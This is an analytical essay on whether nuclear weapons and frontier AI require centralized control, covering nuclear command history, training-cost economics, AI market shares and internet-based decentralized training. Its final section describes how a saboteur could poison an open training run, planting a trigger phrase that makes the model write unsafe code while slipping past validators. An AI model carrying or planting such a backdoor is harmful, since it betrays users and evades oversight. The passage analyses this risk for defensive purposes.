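This was a claim that nuclear weapons require centralized control on a world scale, and it was more carefully reasoned than Winner's, but the plan based on it failed. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946 and made it tougher. Violators would face swift punishment, which no state could veto in the Security Council, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing bombs first, with controls to follow. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The Soviets also did not want foreign owners and inspectors on their territory, or an authority in which America's friends would have the majority. At the end of the year the UN commission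 adopted a report that followed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin had already ordered a crash program in August 1945, so better diplomacy probably would not have saved the plan.

Instead, nuclear programs remained under national ownership, with partial inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promised not to build the bomb and accepted inspectors, while five kept theirs. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive. Today there are nine. Alliances and the cost of fissile material no doubt helped limit the number, and inspection did not stop Iraq from hiding a weapons program until its defeat in 1991, or North Korea from leaving the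 treaty and testing a bomb. Even so, Acheson's consultants have so far proved too pessimistic about what could be achieved without a single owner.

### Guardianship and monarchy

Winner hoped that democracies could keep the habits of nuclear command from spreading into the rest of politics. Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, thought those habits had already damaged political decision-making. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) he described nuclear policy as a case of guardianship, Plato's idea that a minority with superior knowledge and virtue should rule because ordinary people are not competent to. Dahl objected that decisions about nuclear weapons depend on moral judgments as well as technical facts, and that knowing how missiles work does not make anyone better at judging how many foreign civilians a country may threaten to kill for its own safety. He still accepted a role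 for experts, since a democracy can delegate a task and take it back.

Dahl's argument shows that Winner overlooked how much the time available varies between nuclear decisions. A president who hears that missiles are on their way may have ten minutes or less to decide, and no parliament can meet in that time. But a government takes years to decide how many weapons to build, what to aim them at and whether ever to strike first. Secrecy and technical detail make public debate on these matters difficult, but the bomb's destructive power doesn't rule it out.

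Elaine Scarry went further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), arguing that weapons with which a few people can kill many millions are incompatible with democracy. In her reading, the American constitution limits war in two ways. Congress has to declare it, and a large part of the population has to be willing to fight it, since soldiers can refuse. Nuclear weapons remove both limits, because a president acting alone can order their use and a small number of people can carry out the order. Scarry in effect accepted Winner's link between the bomb and authoritarian rule, and she concluded that citizens have to choose between nuclear weapons and self-government and should give up the weapons.

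Her first complaint concerns an arrangement that a legislature could change. No law of physics or article of the Constitution provides that one person may start a nuclear war without anyone else's approval. American practice grew out of Truman's wish to keep the decision from the military, and CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* still describes presidential authority as the solution to the problem of civilian control. Wellerstein (2020), writing about who should make the decision, looked to other countries' programs for alternatives. Members of Congress have proposed a law that would bar the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war. Such a law need not slow a response to an attack, because it would restrict only first strikes, whose timing the president chooses.

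Even the ten-minute deadline depends partly on policy. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, explains that the United States built the ability to respond while under attack, before an enemy could destroy most of its forces and kill the president. He proposed an option to delay the response, which he thought would make everyone safer. A country whose submarines are sure to survive can wait, which gives more people time to take part in the decision. The need for speed is therefore greatest when a state has weapons it might lose in a first strike.

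Giving one person control of nuclear weapons is also dangerous because it offers no protection if the wrong person gains that control. Presidents have come to office with very different experience of nuclear matters, and they consulted advisers without always following their advice, according to a history of sole authority on the site of The Republic of Agora (2025). In August 1991, the plotters of a coup in Moscow cut off the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, from his communications, including the equipment for authorizing a nuclear launch.

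Scarry's second complaint is harder to answer. Even if a parliament unanimously ordered a nuclear attack, the crew of one submarine could carry it out and kill millions of people who had no say. The bomb's destructive power does remove the need to persuade an army, and committees, vetoes and waiting periods don't restore that need, because they only change who gives the order.

### Which parts of the claim hold

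Winner's first two premises, about the bomb's destructive power and the danger of an unauthorized explosion, are well supported. His third, that nothing but centralized control would prevent such an explosion, is true only of some forms of control.

The case for centralized control is most convincing for custody. Every state with the bomb keeps it under armed guard, decides who may come near it, and prepares in peacetime to stop its own people from using it without permission. Democracies and dictatorships both do this, as Winner said they would. It is hard to think of a substitute for such control, since a single failure could destroy a city. However, the control can take the form of codes, separate storage or a rule that no one is ever alone with a weapon, and several of these divide power among people who check one another. Strict discipline also does not guarantee safe custody. In August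 2007 an American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed that they were missing for a day and a half.

Nuclear weapons do not require centralized authority to launch. States have given that authority to presidents, committees, regional commanders, submarine captains and the crew of a bunker. They delegate it because weapons that only the central command can fire may not deter an enemy who can destroy the central command. None of these arrangements has led to an unauthorized nuclear explosion in more than eighty years. That record does not prove them all safe, since a small yearly risk could easily have gone unrealized for that long. Still, a rigid chain of command is one policy among several, and a state that adopts it accepts a greater risk that its weapons will fail when it wants to use them.

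Producing nuclear weapons takes a large industrial organization and probably a government's money, but it does not require a single worldwide owner or public ownership of everything that could help to make a bomb. In Winner's terms, the bomb imposes an internal requirement, strict authority over the people who handle it, but the evidence for an external one is weak. Britain, France and India have remained democracies with nuclear weapons, although Scarry and Dahl are right that their citizens have little say over the weapons. The internal requirement also lasts only while a state keeps its bombs, and it ended in South Africa when the country dismantled its six around 1990.

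## The cost of building a frontier model

In 1945 only a government could pay for an atomic bomb, and most of the money went to a few enormous plants. Frontier AI models are expensive too, mainly because of the computers used to train them. This expense is relevant to only one kind of central control, concentrated ownership, because it could limit ownership of the technology to a few organizations, or just one.

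### Average cost and natural monopoly

A developer pays to train a model once, whether the model then answers one question or a trillion. Call this fixed cost F. Answering each request also takes some computing time and electricity, so let c be the cost of serving one unit, such as a million tokens (the fragments of words in which developers measure text). A developer that sells q units spends F + cq in total, so the average cost of a unit is

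F/q + c.

As q grows, the first term shrinks and the average cost falls towards c. If F is $2 billion and c is $1, the average cost is $3 for a developer that sells one billion units, $1.20 for one that sells ten billion, and $1.02 for one that sells a hundred billion. A very large developer therefore has a much lower average cost than a small one, but only a slightly lower average cost than another large one.

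Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. If a model costs F to train and c per unit to run, one developer spends F + cQ to supply Q units, whereas two spend 2F + cQ between them. A single developer is then cheaper by F, however large the market gets, provided that it can serve everybody at the same unit cost and that customers don't care which model they use. But if a growing firm has to pay more and more for chips and power, c rises with output, and a second firm may lower the total cost. And if the two models are good at different things, the money spent on training the second one isn't wasted.

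Even a true natural monopoly can have several firms. In a market with $100 billion in annual sales, a second $2 billion training run costs the equivalent of 2 percent of those sales, and competition could easily lower prices by more than that. The cost argument shows that a second developer duplicates spending, but whether that developer can survive depends on how much customers spend and how hard the firms compete.

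### How many developers a market can support

If the models were identical and the developers competed only on price, each would undercut the others until the price fell to c. Nobody would then recover the cost of training, and at most one developer would stay in business.

Economists often study a milder form, Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to sell and the price adjusts. Suppose there are N equal firms, and customers spend a fixed total S each year whatever the price. In equilibrium, each firm keeps a fraction 1/N of its revenue after paying to serve its customers. Since its revenue is S/N, it has S/N² left for its fixed cost. Firms keep entering until that sum only just covers F, so the number of firms is

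N = √(S/F).

*Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives a formula in its account of work by the economist John Sutton. The formula implies that a market must be four times as large to support twice as many firms, because a new firm takes customers from the others and also lowers their margins.

S can be, for example, what customers now spend on generative AI. In a podcast interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar estimated this at $110 billion outside China for the year to June 2026. F should be a yearly cost here, because a developer must keep training new models to stay in the market. The table shows how many developers the formula allows, rounded down.

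| Yearly fixed cost per developer | Market of $110 billion | Market of $440 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | 20 |
| $5 billion | 4 | 9 |
| $10 billion | 3 | 6 |
| $30 billion | 1 | 3 |

These numbers are only illustrative. Azhar's estimate includes money that goes to companies such as Cursor, which sells a programming tool, so model developers do not receive all of it. The formula also assumes that developers cover their costs from AI sales each year, but investors fund the losses of some, and Google and Meta can draw on advertising revenue. Still, the example shows why a very expensive technology can have several owners. The number depends on the cost relative to the size of the market, and both have been growing.

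### When spending more buys a better product

The formula treats F as fixed by the technology, like the price of the smallest workable factory. But a developer chooses how much to spend on training, and usually spends more to get a better model. In *Sunk costs and market structure*, Sutton (1991) built a theory around what he called endogenous sunk costs. They are sunk because a firm cannot recover them if it leaves the market, and endogenous because competition between firms determines their size.

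In a small market, improving quality brings in too little extra revenue to justify the expense. As the market grows, the same improvement appeals to more customers, and at some critical size firms begin to outspend one another on quality. The cost of staying in the business then rises with the market. Because existing firms spend the added revenue on quality, there may be no more room for a newcomer than before.

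Ford and Stern work through a numerical case in which the critical market size is 1,000 units. At that point the market supports about three firms. Beyond it the number slowly falls, and their equations imply that it levels off at about 2.6, however large the market becomes. Their example assumes that the cost of quality rises roughly with its square, so a product twice as good costs about four times as much to develop. If the cost rises with some other power γ, the number of firms in a very large market approaches the N that satisfies

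(N − 1)²/N = γ/2.

When γ is 10, each improvement is much more expensive than the last, and the limit is almost seven firms. More firms can therefore survive when extra spending soon stops improving quality, because the leader can't pull far ahead by outspending its rivals.

Developers can use scaling laws to predict roughly how much an AI model's performance will improve with more training compute, which makes it less risky to spend more. But researchers usually measure that improvement as a drop in the model's errors at predicting text, and scaling laws don't predict how much more customers will pay for the better model.

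Sutton later extended the theory from advertising to research and development. His measure of concentration there is alpha, a firm's power to profit from research spending, according to *Technological concentrations*, a review in Times Higher Education. The review praised Sutton's book but found the evidence messier than the theory. Alpha should be lower where customers want different things, since a firm that outspends everyone on one use gains little in the others.

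There is some evidence that AI is such a market. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied the sale of AI models to companies for use in their software, with data from Microsoft's cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace offering hundreds of models. No model led in every kind of use. Programmers wanted models close to the frontier, while people using AI for translation or role-play mostly chose weaker ones. At least 90 percent of the text went through models well below the best available. Spending an extra billion on its best model therefore helps a developer compete for only part of the demand.

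Customers are also not obviously worse off when competition on quality leaves fewer firms. In Ford and Stern's model, the price rises as firms drop out, but quality generally rises much faster, so customers get more for their money. If admitting more developers meant a worse product, some people would prefer fewer developers. That would be a choice between two desirable things, as with Chandler's railways, rather than a failure that nobody could tolerate.

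### What Korinek and Vipra conclude

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have applied this reasoning to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. In the first version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), they expected the market for the most advanced models to be highly concentrated among a few companies. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model.

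A year later, however, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) counted 16 laboratories with models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and described competition as fierce. In a ranking based on users' blind comparisons, the best model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating the second-ranked model and a 58 percent chance of beating the fourth. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, reached third place within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra took this rise as a sign that anyone willing to spend the necessary money could enter the market.

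They still saw a danger of monopoly. Training costs were rising so fast that a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer developers, which they called "a growing force towards natural monopoly". They thought this force was already affecting developers, since in 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired key staff from a smaller AI company that had been training its own models. Market growth worked against this force, but they did not know whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

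AI has been compared with online platforms, many of which went through years of competition before one or two firms came to dominate. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up, so this cause of monopoly is weaker in AI. Habit still keeps customers with the service they know. User data helps a developer improve its models, though it is not the main source of improvement. Developers also compete for a small pool of experienced researchers, who prefer to work where there is plenty of compute.

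The mechanism most likely to leave a single winner is the use of AI models to build their successors, which may let the laboratory with the best model improve fastest and move further ahead. Korinek and Vipra noted that this holds only as long as further progress does not become too difficult too quickly. If it did hold, one organization could end up alone at the frontier even though several others could afford to train a model. But that monopoly would be the result of a race, not something a society had to create in order to have advanced AI.

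### What training and computing hardware cost

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish what they spend on training, and there is no public estimate for the closed models of 2026. Korinek and Vipra cite an older estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. They also report that the compute used for frontier models had grown about 4.1-fold a year over 15 years, while spending on it had grown more slowly, about 3.1-fold a year, because chips had become cheaper. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not salaries or the failed and experimental runs before it.

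If spending had kept growing at that rate from Gemini Ultra's $130 million, a frontier training run would cost almost $4 billion in 2026, though the real figure could be much higher or lower. Korinek and Vipra thought that simple extrapolation might lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, although the growth rate they cite gives about $350 billion for 2030. Either sum is more than customers outside China spent on generative AI in the year to June 2026, so the trend can continue only if the market grows enormously or investors agree to wait a long time for their money. Korinek and Vipra also pointed out that no sector can grow faster than the whole economy forever.

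After the first quarter of 2026, the Financial Times reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined $725 billion or so in capital spending for the year, up from $410 billion in 2025. Much of the increase is for AI, though the money also pays for ordinary cloud computing and other business. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about $35 billion in today's money. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

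The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded from rising training costs that only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. It also warned that a flaw in one widely used model could affect hospitals, banks and computer security at once. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that developers also take a financial risk, because they have to spend the money before they know what a model will be worth. Large companies can survive an expensive failure that would bankrupt a small one.

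Hardware suppliers are more concentrated than developers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training. Korinek and Vipra cite a bank's estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for graphics processors in data centers. That figure excludes other kinds of chips, such as those Google designs for itself. Nvidia outsources its manufacturing, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the finest circuits.

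ASML's monopoly on a chipmaking machine doesn't give it control over the models trained on the resulting chips. It sells to several chipmakers, and neither it nor TSMC decides who may use a chatbot. But many rival developers depend on the same few factories, so a war, an earthquake or an export ban could stop all of them at once. This concentration also makes central control more practical, because anyone seeking it could start with a handful of suppliers instead of millions of users, but it doesn't make central control necessary.

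### Market shares

OpenAI has by far the most users, but the size of its lead depends on what one counts. The table compares two estimates based on data from the analytics firm Similarweb. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) gives shares of visits to chatbot websites. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), a Russian news report, gives an estimate by the marketing agency Graphite that also includes mobile apps.

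| Chatbot | Websites only, September 2026 | Websites and apps, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini (Google) | 25.0% | 5% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4% |
| Grok (xAI) | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 1.5% | Not included |
| Perplexity | 0.9% | 0.9% |

By a common measure, the website market is as concentrated as one with about 2.6 firms of equal size, or 1.5 once apps are included. Both figures indicate a highly concentrated market. ChatGPT, the leader, had 71.8 percent of website visits in October 2025. Its share fell over the next year even though its visits increased, because Gemini and Claude grew much faster.

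Neither estimate covers companies that connect their software directly to a model, or AI built into office programs or search engines. In the business market that Demirer and colleagues studied, the market leader changed often. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models at the end of the year had held only a fifth of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. The OpenRouter data probably overstate how often customers switch models, because the service is designed to make switching easy. In the Microsoft data, more than half of the firms used only one model in a given month.

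### More developers and cheaper models

At least five American companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta) and at least four Chinese ones (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu) now have strong general-purpose models. Europe has fewer, and the best known is France's Mistral. Many more firms develop less capable models or adapt other people's. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of organizations with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Most of the newcomers published their weights, while the number of developers of closed models hardly changed, as one would expect if the most expensive part of the market is the hardest to enter.

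These developers are less independent of one another than their number suggests. Korinek and Vipra list Microsoft and Nvidia as investors in both OpenAI and Mistral, Alphabet and Amazon as investors in Anthropic, and Alibaba and Tencent as investors in Moonshot. A company that rents its computers from an investor that also sells a rival model may be in a weak position if the two have a dispute. Even so, several such investors compete with one another in the United States and China.

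Meanwhile, models of a given ability have become much cheaper. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of using a model as capable as the best of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold. Prices can fall because of cheaper chips, smaller models or thinner profits, so this does not measure the cost of training directly, but training has become cheaper too. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million, and V3 was better than the original GPT-4. That sum covers only rented computing time for one run, not research, staff or earlier experiments, so a newcomer could not have built the same model for $5.6 million. Still, it is far less than the estimated $130 million for the compute used to train Gemini Ultra a year earlier.

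Each new generation of frontier models costs more to build than the last, but reproducing the abilities of any given generation gets cheaper over time. Cost can therefore justify the claim that AI requires centralized control only for the most advanced models at any given moment. Having those models matters more to a government or company that fears falling behind its rivals than to someone who needs a translation.

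Public institutions can also build models. In September 2025, two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a publicly funded model. They published its weights along with the training data and code, which most developers of open-weight models do not release. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, or roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations in total.

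Apertus was about as good as open-weight models from the year before, and well behind the best closed models of its time. It shows that a small, rich country can afford a useful model of its own and let outsiders inspect how it was made, but not that public institutions can keep up with companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year. A group of countries might do better if they shared the cost. Many small owners of computers might too, if they could train a model together on their own machines.

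### The nuclear power of the digital world

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, wrote that one could call large AI models "the nuclear power of the digital world" because only powerful entities can control and operate them, and only centrally, while everyone else rents access. He was disputing the idea that AI is becoming democratic because more businesses can use it. To Rehak, democratic control means that communities have a say in how a system works, and he thought this was an illusion for large language models. Developers have to collect and check data from around the world, train the model, pay people to correct its answers, and repeat much of this as the data gets old. He argued that giving away software or medium-sized models does not change this, because recipients still lack what they would need to build such a model themselves.

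He is right that almost no one can afford to build a frontier model, and that people who download a model depend on somebody else to make the next one. But he doesn't distinguish building a model from operating it. Open-weight models have many operators, though the best of these models trail the best closed ones. According to Demirer and colleagues, by late 2025, 90 companies were selling access to models, mainly open-weight ones, through OpenRouter, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models. The developer of an open-weight model does not control what these companies charge.

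The comparison to nuclear power also proves less than Rehak intends, because nuclear power does not have a single owner. Private companies run licensed reactors in the United States. His own examples of organizations that can afford large models are OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which are in two rival countries and have very different owners. If AI resembles nuclear power in cost, we should expect a limited number of large operators, but cost alone is no reason for a single chain of command.

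Only rich organizations can build frontier models today, and this has been true for several years. It would stop being true if progress at the frontier slowed and others caught up, or if many small owners learned to pool their computers.

The cost of frontier models doesn't mean that one organization must build them. A single developer would avoid duplicated training, but customers and investors are now paying for about ten developers to duplicate it. Sutton's theory gives a reason to expect few firms at the frontier even in a huge market, and the number could well fall. In the model that Ford and Stern worked through, however, the limit was between two and three firms. By the simple formula above, cost alone would leave only one firm if a year at the frontier cost more than a quarter of everything customers spend.

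The weakest argument for centralized control is that the state must build or own frontier models. No company would have paid for the Manhattan Project in 1945, because the project had no product to sell. AI developers do have products to sell, and four companies now plan to spend in a year about twenty times what the project cost. A government might still want its own model for defense, or so its citizens don't have to rely on foreign companies, but the expense of building models doesn't require it to take over anyone else's.

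This could change if a new generation of models cost more than customers and investors would pay. The developers would then have to merge, turn to governments for the money, as the physicists did in the 1940s, or stop at the models they already had. Those models would still work and would become cheaper to run, so a society that refused to pay for the next generation would not have to give up AI.

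## Training one model on computers with many owners

Many people could share the cost of training a large model if each contributed computers they already owned. Several small companies have trained language models this way over ordinary internet connections, sometimes with hundreds of machines. Their results are evidence about whether a model has to be trained in one place, under one owner.

"Decentralized training" can also mean that a large cloud company spreads a training run across several of its own data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes this from communities training a model over the internet. The companies' main motive is electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that it is hard to find five gigawatts of power in one place in the United States. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized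 training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. A company that did this would still own the whole run, so only independent owners pooling their computers could weaken the link between large models and concentrated ownership. Slow connections are an obstacle to both kinds of training.

### Why training usually happens in one place

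In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different text. For every weight, each group calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change that weight to predict the text better. The groups average their gradients before starting the next step, so that all the copies change in the same way. Since there is one gradient for every weight, the groups exchange about as much data in each step as the model contains.

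A data center can do this in under a second because the links between its chips typically carry hundreds of gigabits per second, with delays of a few millionths of a second (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Internet connections are about a thousand times slower, and their delays are thousands of times longer. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years using the ordinary method over home connections.

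Every machine also has to wait for the slowest one. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A company that owns its cluster can replace a faulty part and resume from a saved copy. Volunteers who switch their machines off without warning would interrupt such a run far more often.

### How DiLoCo works

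Google DeepMind, which has data centers of its own, developed the method behind most of the recent runs. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone most of the time. One round has five steps:

1. All k sites start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the text for H steps, without contacting the others. Site i ends up with weights θᵢ.
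3. Each site sends the difference θ − θᵢ between the shared starting point and its own result.
4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
5. A second procedure, the outer optimizer, uses Δ to update the shared weights, and the next round starts from there.

DiLoCo's outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the earlier updates, so the shared model moves further when successive updates point the same way. Subtracting Δ from θ without momentum, which would make the new model the average of the sites' models, worked poorly in the tests.

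The main test of DiLoCo trained a model with 150 million weights at eight sites, which exchanged updates every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, where a lower number means the model predicts text better. Ordinary training with the same amount of text and computing reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. Taking eight times as many ordinary steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised DiLoCo's perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

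These models were tiny, with at most 400 million weights, and later measurements were less favorable. According to figures that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight harms the model as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a centralized run to produce an equally good model.

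### Bandwidth and compression

A model with 10 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending it over a line that carries one gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. If the sites exchanged that much after every step, each step would include a wait of at least 160 seconds. With one exchange every 500 steps, the wait averages

160 / 500 = 0.32 seconds per step.

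How much this matters depends on how long the computing takes. INTELLECT-1, a real model of this size, took about 38 minutes to compute 100 steps, or 23 seconds each. Sites that exchanged data after every step would spend 87 percent of their time waiting, compared with 1.4 percent if they exchanged every 500 steps (H = 500). At a typical home upload speed of about 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take 44 minutes, which adds about 5 seconds per step when spread over 500 steps. These figures leave out the time each site needs to receive the result.

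A site can compress its messages by using fewer bits for each number or by sending only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) did both in *Covenant-72B*. They divided most of the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That is 896 bits per block instead of the 131,072 needed to send every number at 32 bits, a 146-fold reduction. Each site stores what it leaves out and adds most of it to later messages, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

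For the 10-billion-weight model, this method would shrink the message from 20 gigabytes to about 0.27 gigabytes, which would take 2.2 seconds to send. Sites can therefore exchange updates more often, before their copies drift far apart. The Covenant run exchanged updates every 30 steps and spent about 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing.

### What the runs have produced

The table lists four models trained from scratch over the internet. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B are estimates based on the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

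| Model | Weights | Training text | Participants and hardware | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Approved sites, up to 14 at once, with 112 H100 chips | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved sites on the company's Psyche network | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Open to anyone with eight B200 chips; up to 20 contributors at once, at least 70 in all | 4.8 × 10²³ |
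| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion tokens | Open to owners of suitable graphics cards; about 60 machines at once, 330 in all, plus the company's own | 3.1 × 10²² |

Lidin and colleagues tested the first three of these models alongside two trained in ordinary data centers, LLM360's K2 and Meta's Llama 2. The scores are percentages of correct answers. MMLU consists of exam questions with four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. ARC-Challenge tests school science, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage.

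| Model | Training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10 billion) | Internet | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Consilience (40 billion) | Internet | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 (65 billion) | Data center | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | Data center | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B was thus roughly as good as Llama 2, although it was trained on only about half as much text. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, and developers have since learned to select better training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Covenant's own developers also made the comparison. After further training as a chatbot, their model solved 63.9 percent of the problems in a test of school mathematics, while K2's chat version solved 79.0 percent. Consilience did no better than guessing on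 MMLU, so a larger model and more participants don't guarantee quality.

Even the Covenant run used only about a thirteenth of the compute used to train Apertus, the Swiss public model. The run showed that strangers can jointly train a model with tens of billions of weights, which few people would have expected from the 5,000-year calculation. It did not show that they can train a frontier model.

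The Pluralis run used much weaker hardware. Most of its contributors had consumer graphics cards, which cannot hold a whole model during training, so Avraham and colleagues divided the model's layers into seven stages and gave each machine one stage. The machines passed intermediate results from stage to stage for every piece of text, and the developers compressed these results about a hundredfold. The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting those who came back, and training recovered by itself after many of them left at once.

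Per unit of computing power, the system processed text at 63 percent of the rate of a cluster of H100 chips. The model's errors in predicting text stayed close to those of a comparison model trained in a data center. However, the comparison model had the same compressed design, and its training stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much the compression reduced the model's quality.

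In a press release, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) said it had trained an even larger model, with 107 billion weights, in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile. It also promised to retrain the model in public and publish the weights.

Reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, is easier to distribute. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Each machine can generate attempts on its own with a slightly outdated copy of the model. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. Epoch AI reports that the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. The method still requires a model that someone has already trained.

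Prime Intellect then did a larger run of this kind, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster. Epoch AI thinks its success prepares the way for larger decentralized runs. But the choice of a single cluster also suggests that a company with unusual experience of distributed training found centralized training more practical when it wanted a better model.

### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousand times less compute than the training runs for the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

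Epoch doubted that they could find enough computers to keep growing so fast. It compared them with two other networks that pool hardware from many owners:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. In 100 days, that would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to those behind GPT-4 and other models of its generation.
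- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money would pay for an AI data center of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for the frontier at the time.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that the largest decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. If training runs also lasted longer, the networks could train models on 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as before. Epoch AI still did not expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade. That forecast also matters to regulators who hope to monitor training by watching large data centers.

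The range is wide because nobody knows how many owners would take part. The largest data center holds less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing power, so almost all of it is elsewhere. But large companies own much of the rest and have their own uses for it. A frontier company also has little reason to train over the internet when it can afford a more efficient data center.

The 2026 runs in the table did not continue the 20-fold growth. Covenant-72B used less compute than the 6 × 10²³ operations at the top of Epoch's range for earlier runs, and Pluralis-8B used less than INTELLECT-1. Frontier developers have continued to build larger clusters, so the gap has probably widened.

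### Cheating, payment and control

An open run must handle participants who send useless or harmful updates. Covenant used a system called Gauntlet, in which a validator tests some of the updates on a small amount of text and scores them by how much they improve the model's predictions. To catch people who copy others' work, the validator checks whether an update helps more with the text assigned to that participant than with other text. It also scales updates so that no single one dominates the average. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used those from about 17.

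Such tests catch careless and lazy participants more easily than patient saboteurs. An update could improve the model's general predictions and still plant a hidden flaw, such as making it write unsafe code when a prompt contains a particular phrase. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) notes that one earlier scheme for distributed training could handle machines that failed but not malicious ones. Epoch AI thinks that problems of trust and coordination will not ultimately prevent large runs, but no run so far has been valuable enough to attract a determined attack.

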